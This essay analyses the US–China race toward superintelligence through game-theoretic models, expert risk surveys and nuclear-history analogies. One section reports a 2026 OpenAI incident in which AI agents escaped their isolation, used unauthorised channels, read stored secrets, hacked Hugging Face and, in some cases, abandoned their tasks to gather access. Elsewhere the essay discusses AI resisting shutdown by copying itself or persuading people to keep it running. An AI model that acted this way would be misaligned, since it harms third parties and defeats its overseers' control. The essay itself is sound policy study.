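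Aschenbrenner proposes locking down the laboratories. Katzke and Futerman reply that China will keep up if it can steal the technology, and may attack the project if it cannot and believes that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless. Strict secrecy and surveillance could also drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the work in one place would make it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman may overstate the danger of an attack, since Chinese leaders would have to be very sure of the threat before risking a nuclear war. Theft is much more likely. Better security is worth having in any case, but the need for it does not justify building American models faster.

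None of this settles what to do about a rival who will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to answer that question because they think no real country is certain to race. The answer in Katzke and Futerman's table is to race too. Someone convinced that China cannot be deterred, persuaded or bargained with can therefore accept their whole analysis and still want the United States to race.

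Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose another way to prepare for such a rival. They want the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, coming second would be less terrible, and the United States could hold back without trusting China as much.

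### Spending a lead on safety

Some advocates want to race because they fear losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two months ahead would have no time for caution, but one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead. It might pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. The United States could then use its position to impose safety rules on everyone else. He compares this with the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American power backed the rules.

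This is a serious argument. If China is close behind, a frightened American government would be unlikely to pause for safety tests, and a longer lead would at least make a pause possible.

Rendall and colleagues replied in October 2026 that it is unclear how the plan would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting American rules, or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. And Aschenbrenner assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

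The last and most damaging objection, made by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that racing erodes the leader's ability to slow down, and a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader does slow down. A government that has spent years treating every delay as help to China may find it hard to order one. Racing also uses up the time that the lead is supposed to provide. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next. Aschenbrenner could reply that the months just before superintelligence are worth more than the years before them, because researchers would then have the most capable AI to study and to help them. But the United States would have to recognise those months when they came, and nobody Qian interviewed in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

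Katzke and Futerman argue that China would hold off from attacking an American project only if it did not understand the danger, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win the race. If China did not understand the danger, there would be no reason to race. China is also unlikely to be unaware of the project's progress, because such a project would be hard to hide. That leaves a close race, in which the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. A long lead might allow time for that work, but it would also give China the strongest reason to attack.

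A lead can grow because the leader speeds up or because the rival slows down. Chip controls and better protection against theft could lengthen the American lead without making American AI advance any faster, although China might respond to chip controls by trying harder. Wanting a safety margin is therefore a better reason to adopt those measures than to speed up American development.

### Whether the nuclear race was a prisoner's dilemma

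The political scientist Robert Jervis linked arms races to the security dilemma in a 1978 essay. As Abraham and colleagues summarise it, the dilemma is sharpest when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Unsure of each other's intentions, both sides build up to avoid being exploited. Fear drives such a race, and reassurance could in principle end it. That sounds more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman cite Jervis's essay when they introduce the trust dilemma.

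One way to tell a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma is to look at what a government did when it learned that its rival was not racing. Einstein was in a trust dilemma, since he regretted his part once he knew that Germany had failed to build a bomb. The American government kept building weapons after the German threat had ended and after the missile gap had proved false, as a government in a prisoner's dilemma would.

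But this evidence is ambiguous. The United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, and in 1961 it could reasonably expect the Soviet missile threat to return. American leaders may also have kept going because it is hard to stop a huge programme, which has little to do with either game.

The later reductions are evidence against this argument. The world's nuclear stockpiles have fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986. If each superpower had always gained by having more weapons, whatever the other did, such a long decline would be surprising. It would still be possible, because players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly with no known end. Each holds back because it expects the other to punish cheating in later rounds.

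The game therefore probably changed during the nuclear race. The two countries behaved as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma while building their arsenals, and later had reasons for mutual restraint, whether because the payoffs had changed or because they expected to keep dealing with each other for decades.

Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a single event that ends the rivalry, after which nobody can punish a country for having cheated. They would be right if the winner gained a decisive advantage, and restraint would then be harder to sustain than it was between the nuclear powers. If the winner gained only a temporary lead, the rivalry would continue, and the loser could still catch up, retaliate or bargain.

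## Who is harmed if the technology goes wrong

A nuclear weapon does its harm after somebody decides to use it, and the harm falls first on the target. During the Cold War, Soviet missiles were the obvious threat to the survival of the United States. American missiles endangered Americans too, but mainly because they might frighten the Soviet Union into firing first.

A country could lose control of a superintelligence without anyone deciding to attack, and the harm would fall on its own people as well as everyone else. If this danger is real, either a Chinese project or an American one could harm the United States. Chinese restraint would protect Americans, as Soviet restraint did, and American restraint would protect them too.

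A country that gives up an AI system it could not control removes a danger to itself, whatever its rival does, though it may face another danger if it falls behind. In the nuclear arms race, by contrast, a country in 1960 lost some of its security by giving up a missile and hoped for something in return.

Before comparing AI systems to Trojan horses, Grace had compared the AI race, in Time in 2023, to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. Grace points out that one side can at least hope to win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

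The image is slightly unfair to the person who sprints. If Bob is about to run, standing still won't keep anyone from falling in. The crowd's best choice depends on how likely Bob is to run and how likely the ice is to break under him.

### How a builder could lose control

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, but the rewards only roughly measure what people want. Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Trainers can see what a system does but mostly don't know why, so it may behave differently after training. A system could harm people without being hostile to them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose anthill lies where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

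Many researchers also expect advanced AI to seek power, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. For the same reason, it might resist being switched off by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to leave it running. Researchers still disagree about how likely all this is. In a 2023 review, Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

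Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that people who want to race have already accepted the premises that make racing dangerous. If a superintelligence could defeat any army, then an uncontrolled one could defeat the army of the country that built it. A superintelligence would also have to outclass every other advanced AI system to give its owner a decisive advantage, which suggests that it had improved extremely fast. Methods of control that worked on earlier systems might then fail, and there would be little time to find new ones.

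The point about armies is almost a matter of logic. The point about speed is more speculative, but supporters of racing can't easily reject it, since many of them expect an intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could overpower a nuclear state can reasonably worry less about losing control of it, but also has less reason to race for it.

### The incident of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a small example of harm to the builder. The company was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They were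 mainly looking for ways to pass the test.

OpenAI's own systems were harmed first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company investigated after an outage in early July. It resumed work believing it had fixed the problem, but within days the agents were communicating again by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including some from a tool the company used to monitor its own security. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

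Nobody had decided to attack either company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group, a modest version of the power-seeking researchers had predicted. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

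The incident was far from a catastrophe. The agents were working with reduced safeguards on a test that rewarded hacking, and they often got in one another's way. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening, and it says that customers' data and its products were unaffected. The incident is good evidence that a builder can be among the first victims of its own system and can be slow to notice, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a builder could lose control permanently.

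### When racing pays

Suppose that a country that races is certain to build superintelligence first, and let *q* be the chance that it then loses control. If it holds back instead, let *r* be the chance that its rival builds superintelligence, and *s* the chance that the rival loses control. Human extinction has a badness of 1, and loss of control counts as extinction. An outcome where the rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it has a badness of *L*, and every other outcome has a badness of 0.

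The expected badness of racing is simply *q*. If the country holds back, the rival builds superintelligence with probability *r*, and the result is either loss of control or the rival's controlled success. Racing therefore pays only if

*q* < *r*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*L*]

The table sets *q* at 0.1 throughout, a 10 per cent chance that the racing country loses control.

| | *r* | *s* | *L* | Badness of holding back | Better choice |
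|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination is as bad as extinction | 0.2 | any | 1 | 0.2 | Race |
| Domination is less bad | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.074 | Hold back |
| Domination is less bad, but the rival is certain to build | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | Race |

The first row is Katzke and Futerman's example of a government that feels forced to race. Because they treat Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it makes no difference whether China would keep control of its system. In the second row the government considers domination nearly a third as bad as extinction, and it should hold back. In the third row it should race again, because China will build superintelligence anyway. With these values of *s* and *L*, the government should race once the chance of China building superintelligence passes about 27 per cent.

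Two governments could agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still make opposite choices because they disagree about China. This is one reason evidence about China's intentions matters so much. An American who wrongly believes China is certain to build superintelligence will accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid a danger that is in fact smaller.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including the value of a controlled American superintelligence, which might cure diseases and make people much richer. If that were a twentieth as good as extinction is bad, the net badness of racing would fall from 0.1 to 0.055, and the government in the second row should race after all. Supporters of racing would probably think a twentieth far too low. But holding back might only postpone these benefits, in which case the country would lose only some years of them.

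The formula also assumes that racing guarantees first place. Suppose instead that China has a 30% chance of winning. The badness of racing would then be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.37, or 0.181. That is more than twice the badness of holding back in the second row, but only about half the badness of holding back in the third. Racing could also start a war or make China more likely to build superintelligence, and hurrying could raise *q*.

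### How likely experts think it is

Nobody can measure *q*. People in the field guess at "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99 per cent or more. Some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people who give the same number may expect different outcomes.

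Surveys give lower figures. In a 2023 survey answered by thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of something like human extinction was 5 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One version of the question produced a median of 10 per cent. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of researchers in the same survey thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This is a different question from extinction, because a system might seek power and fail to get it.

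Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent estimates from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, which makes the higher figure seem more relevant. But that figure covers deliberate attacks and other disasters involving AI as well as loss of control, and it excludes a takeover that killed few people.

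Other researchers have different worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4 per cent of the responses named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent. Karanam sees these results as a corrective to headlines about extinction.

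This survey is fair evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction very unlikely. Respondents answered a question about their worries, not about probabilities, and someone could see a 5 per cent chance of extinction while worrying more about fraud that is already happening. The results of the two surveys are therefore compatible.

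James Fearon, who argued that superintelligence could not easily defeat nuclear deterrence, asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

In the second row of the table, racing is the better choice only if *q* is below 7.4 per cent. By that test, the median researcher's estimate in 2023 favoured racing on most versions of the question, and the median expert's estimate in 2026 favoured holding back if progress was rapid. The comparison is rough, because the surveys asked about all AI development over many decades, while *q* concerns a single project. A careful project might be much safer than these figures suggest, and a hurried one more dangerous. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that expert views on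 the likelihood of losing control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Someone who thinks *q* is one in a thousand should race in all three rows of the table. A low *q* is probably the best argument for racing, better than any argument about China. But it requires confidence that the danger is small, and people who are confident because they doubt that superintelligence is possible have no reason to race for it.

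### Nuclear dangers to the builder

The Manhattan Project's scientists also feared that their weapon would destroy everyone, including themselves. In 1942 they considered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. If the reaction spread, a single test might burn up the atmosphere.

Arthur Compton was warning of a German bomb when he and Oppenheimer discussed the danger that a nuclear weapon could set the planet on fire. Seventeen years later, he told the novelist Pearl Buck that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Her account appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

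According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer nevertheless continued because they worried that Hitler's scientists were working on a bomb. Compton reportedly told Buck that he approved the first test only after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

Taken literally, Compton's remark about slavery means that no chance of ending humanity is worth taking, but he accepted a very small one when he approved the test. The formula suggests that this was reasonable, even if he hated the gamble as much as he said. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of a German bomb, and that a Nazi victory would have been only a hundred-thousandth as bad as extinction, which is surely too low an estimate. Holding back would still have been as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, about three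 times the risk Compton accepted.

The physicist Hans Bethe later objected that there had been "no chance whatever" of setting the atmosphere alight, according to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists supports him. They found that burning air would lose more energy than it produced, so the reaction would die out.

So for a time the bomb threatened its builders in the way superintelligence might, but physicists could use known physics to settle the question before anyone exploded a bomb. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Judging by his own words, Compton would probably have stopped if he had faced estimates of the risk ranging from almost nothing to 99 per cent, with a median of 5 or 10 per cent.

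A different miscalculation did happen in 1954, when a nuclear test at Bikini was more powerful than expected. The error was serious, but the harm it could do was limited because a bomb can explode only once and cannot copy itself or stop anyone from cancelling the next test.

Accidental launch is the closest nuclear parallel to loss of control. A false alarm or a faulty computer could start a war that neither government wanted, and a country's own missiles would have helped to destroy it. Automation could increase this danger. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker countries that were losing ground.

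A country that launched a nuclear weapon by accident would be harmed mostly by its enemy's retaliation. If the enemy had no nuclear weapons, the country would be fairly safe from its own mistake. An uncontrolled superintelligence could harm the country that built it even if every rival had disarmed.

Nuclear winter could harm an attacker even if nobody retaliated. Smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, so a country could starve after its own successful first strike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that compared AI to nuclear winter focused on complex chains of failure, but nuclear winter is also a better analogy for loss of control than a nuclear attack is, because it harms the attacker too. The two differ in what triggers the disaster. The nuclear powers kept huge arsenals for decades without causing a nuclear winter because nobody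 used them, whereas a superintelligence could escape control while its builders were still testing it.

People can also use AI as a weapon. If a government sends autonomous drones against an enemy, or uses AI to break into the enemy's power stations, the attack is deliberate and the target suffers first. The nuclear comparison works well here. A country's own restraint does little to protect it from such attacks, so it has good reason to keep up with a rival's weapons and build defences. Someone who fears both Chinese cyberattacks and losing control of superintelligence can consistently want the United States to compete in military AI and hold back on superintelligence.

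The two dangers may be hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's agents were doing a hacking exercise when they attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. A government that built stronger agents to use against a rival would have to worry that they might get into its own networks.

### Whether a worse catastrophe would deter anyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race has begun, the prospect of a worse shared disaster does not make both countries more careful. He models two players who each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, but if the system is misaligned, both suffer the same ruin.

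Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. If ruin is equally likely and equally bad either way, it cancels out of the comparison. Only the prize then affects the choice, so each player hurries, however terrible the ruin would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because players can expect to lose by deploying in more cases but behave as before. He also concludes that warning shots, or disasters short of extinction, will not stop the race.

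This result follows from the formula. If the rival is certain to build superintelligence and just as likely to lose control, then *r* is 1 and *s* equals *q*. Racing is then the better choice if *q* is less than *q* + (1 − *q*)*L*, which is true whenever domination is at all bad and catastrophe is not certain.

The danger cancels out only if both assumptions hold. Tan says openly that his model treats the rival's acceleration as the default, not as a choice that anyone could influence. If *r* is below 1, holding back might mean that nobody builds the system. If the rival is more careful, holding back lowers the danger even when the rival builds. Suppose the United States had a 30 per cent chance of losing control and China only a 10 per cent chance, and that Chinese domination was a tenth as bad as extinction. The badness of holding back would be 0.19 even if China was certain to build, so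 the United States would do better to let China win.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or to pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, but if a pausing country wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all race, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

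The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries. Each figure is the value of *C* above which a country is better off pausing.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

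In the first case, if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between those values they face a trust dilemma, where each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Uncertainty about who would win makes pausing easier, because a sprint is then less likely to change the result.

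A country that is well ahead has little to gain by hurrying, while the country behind is more tempted to cut corners because caution would leave it almost no chance of winning. If this is right, a pause that suited the United States might not suit China.

The two models differ on whether holding back makes anyone safer. Tan assumes the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting achieves nothing. Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that pauses and still wins removes the danger completely. Neither assumption is very realistic. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two countries' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them builds superintelligence even if both pause. What they call a moratorium is a slower race with no danger.

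They acknowledge several other omissions, such as the possibility that a country that lost the race might build its own superintelligence later, creating a second risk of disaster. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe, so those two have a stake in the debate. Their central point still seems right. If a careful project is much safer than a hurried one, a bigger potential catastrophe gives a country more reason to be careful.

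The response to the July incident partly supports both theoretical models. OpenAI quarantined the model that was mainly responsible, delayed some training runs and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when safety required it. This was a stronger response to a warning shot than Tan's argument suggests. But the company was also preparing to release its next model.

### People who would take the gamble

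Some Americans in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than red". In the formula, they would set *L* at 1 or higher. The political scientist Nathan Sears has argued that states that care about survival should not think this way, since no nation can outlive humanity. Katzke and Futerman's example shows why a government might think this way anyway.

Even if Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, the United States should race only if it is less likely to lose control than China is to build superintelligence. A government that saw a 25 per cent chance of losing control and a 20 per cent chance of China building superintelligence should hold back.

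Setting *L* at 1 is also hard to defend. Most people who live under dictatorships want to go on living, and dictatorships have so far ended. A supporter of racing could answer that a dictatorship with superintelligent surveillance might last forever. That possibility is a reason to set *L* higher than past experience would suggest, but even a permanent dictatorship would leave billions of people alive.

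People outside the United States and China would bear the risk of an AI race without having much stake in who won. A Brazilian might prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, but not by enough to justify a 10 per cent chance of dying. Neither the United States nor China needs Brazilians' consent to take that risk.

Leaders may also take the gamble without noticing it. A leader who sets *q* at zero will race for any prize. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also worry that policymakers will become complacent if early attempts at control seem to work, just as decades without a nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will always succeed.

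Companies have a different reason to accept too much risk. Their executives and shareholders would receive most of the profits from success, while everyone would share the risk of extinction. Grace wrote in Time that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. In lesser disasters, most of the damage can also fall on people outside the company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran them.

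Tan shows that the problem remains even if each player fully accounts for its own ruin. In a two-player race, each ignores the other's loss and so counts only half the total. He proposes making developers legally liable for the whole loss, or requiring the winner to share enough of the prize that coming second is no longer a disaster.

Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so liability might seem unable to deter developers from risking it. Tan replies that a developer cannot know in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable disaster or extinction, so the fear of paying for a survivable one would discourage it from risking either. This is plausible for a company that could afford to pay, but a company can lose no more than it owns, and a disaster far short of extinction could cost more than that. Liability would also do little to restrain governments, since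 no court could make the United States or China pay. An agreement to share the prize could work between countries, but the loser would have to trust the winner to honor it.

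## How racing weakens safety

A country or company that fears falling behind may skip precautions it would otherwise take, so a race can make a technology more dangerous than it needs to be. The nuclear comparison works well here. The United States took serious risks with its own weapons during the Cold War, and some of the people who approved those risks knew what could go wrong.

### Bombers, commanders and locks

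In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but one completed most of its arming steps. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

The bomber was flying over American farmland with live weapons because the US government feared a surprise attack on its air bases, which the Gaither panel had warned about in 1957. Keeping some armed bombers in the air made retaliation more certain but accidents at home more likely. The fear was exaggerated, since the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union did not exist.

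President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might then start a nuclear war. He kept the decision secret, so he seems to have wanted to win a war rather than deter one.

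In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its own weapons, because a code that arrived late could stop a crew from firing in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that when the Minuteman missiles did get locks, the command set the codes to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

The Bikini test of 1954 is a weaker example, because nobody had knowingly given up safety for speed. The bomb's designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add little to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A slower programme might have caught the mistake.

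### A model of a safety race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this kind of pressure into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race has five steps:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
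3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. The winner gets 1 if its AI succeeds. A disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

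A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An American government that considered Chinese domination as bad as extinction would have an enmity of 1.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.6 and Team B 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both take every precaution, A wins by 0.6 to 0.2. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety level to just under 0.6, and it will, because it prefers a nearly 60 per cent chance of success to letting A win. A then cuts its own safety to get back in front, and B cuts again. This stops when A's safety level reaches 0.4, because A then scores 1.2, which B cannot beat even with no precautions. A still wins, but now with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

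If enmity were 0.5, B would benefit somewhat from A's success and would give up sooner, so A could keep its safety level at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the model's formulas to races where µ is 2, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

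| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, if µ, the importance of skill, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

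Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is just behind also knows that a little extra speed would change the outcome, so it has more reason to take risks than a team that doesn't know where it stands. If enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

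In the model, knowing rivals' capabilities does harm when the race is close, but a leader that knows its lead is large enough can take every precaution. This is consistent with the missile gap, when the Soviet Union was far behind and the United States would have been calmer if it had known how few missiles the Soviets had. AI companies can compare themselves with their rivals on public tests within days of a release, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left.

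The model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, that no government can intervene, and that each unit of safety given up adds a unit of speed, so its percentages are not forecasts. If precautions slowed development only a little, the race would be much safer.

### A race in which rivals can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds the option to wait. It combines the security dilemma with economists' models of companies racing for a patent. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. Choosing the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can deploy it safely, unless its rival wins first.

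Enmity is again dangerous, but safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Both states can hold back from using the most powerful version if each deployment has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but both always use it if that chance is below about 17 per cent. Research that cut the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, though further improvements would eventually make the race safer again.

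The two models disagree about close races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when everyone's capability is known, a smaller lead means more danger until the leader has no safety left to cut. Stafford and colleagues find the same only if enmity is moderate or the state behind is too weak to have much chance of winning. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it will gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. They compare this to the end of a running race, where runners far behind give up and those who are level might win honestly, but one who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. Hatz summarises Stafford and colleagues' model as a warning about closely matched competitors, which leaves out the case where a closer race is safer.

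The models disagree because they determine the winner differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader who knows its rival's capability can always cut its precautions just enough to stay in front, so the team behind never wins. In the later model, a deployment can fail, which gives the state behind a chance. That seems more realistic. It also suggests a drawback to keeping China a few months behind with chip controls. If China's leaders feared an American victory enough, they might take risks that they would not take as equals.

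### Pressure on AI companies

American politicians openly use the race as an argument against regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

People inside the companies also describe the pressure to keep racing. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

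On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Three days later Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control.

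Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls to slow down on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

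Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Training would continue, but more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within days. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

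Any of these companies could slow down alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that they would rather slow down together because they compete with one another and with China, and because Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* adds that antitrust law might not allow a joint slowdown.

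Their calls fit a trust dilemma, but a company that asks for limits on everyone loses nothing until the limits exist. Established companies may also gain from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

### Whether the pressure has lowered safety

A company can resist competitive pressure, so evidence of pressure is not enough to show that competition made it less careful. That also requires evidence of what the company would have done without competitors, which is harder to find.

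The clearest examples come from OpenAI in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time some testers got to check new models from months to days, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. That month the company also published a new safety policy that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Even so, the policy allows the kind of step-by-step cuts to safety that *Racing to the Precipice* describes.

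Employees' accusations are weaker evidence. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. In November more than two dozen people told Axios about disputes inside Anthropic and OpenAI over their strongest unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says some of them feared that executives would put profit before safety. These people know the companies well, but their fear isn't evidence that executives have already done so.

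Both companies also appear to have put safety before speed. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking skills.

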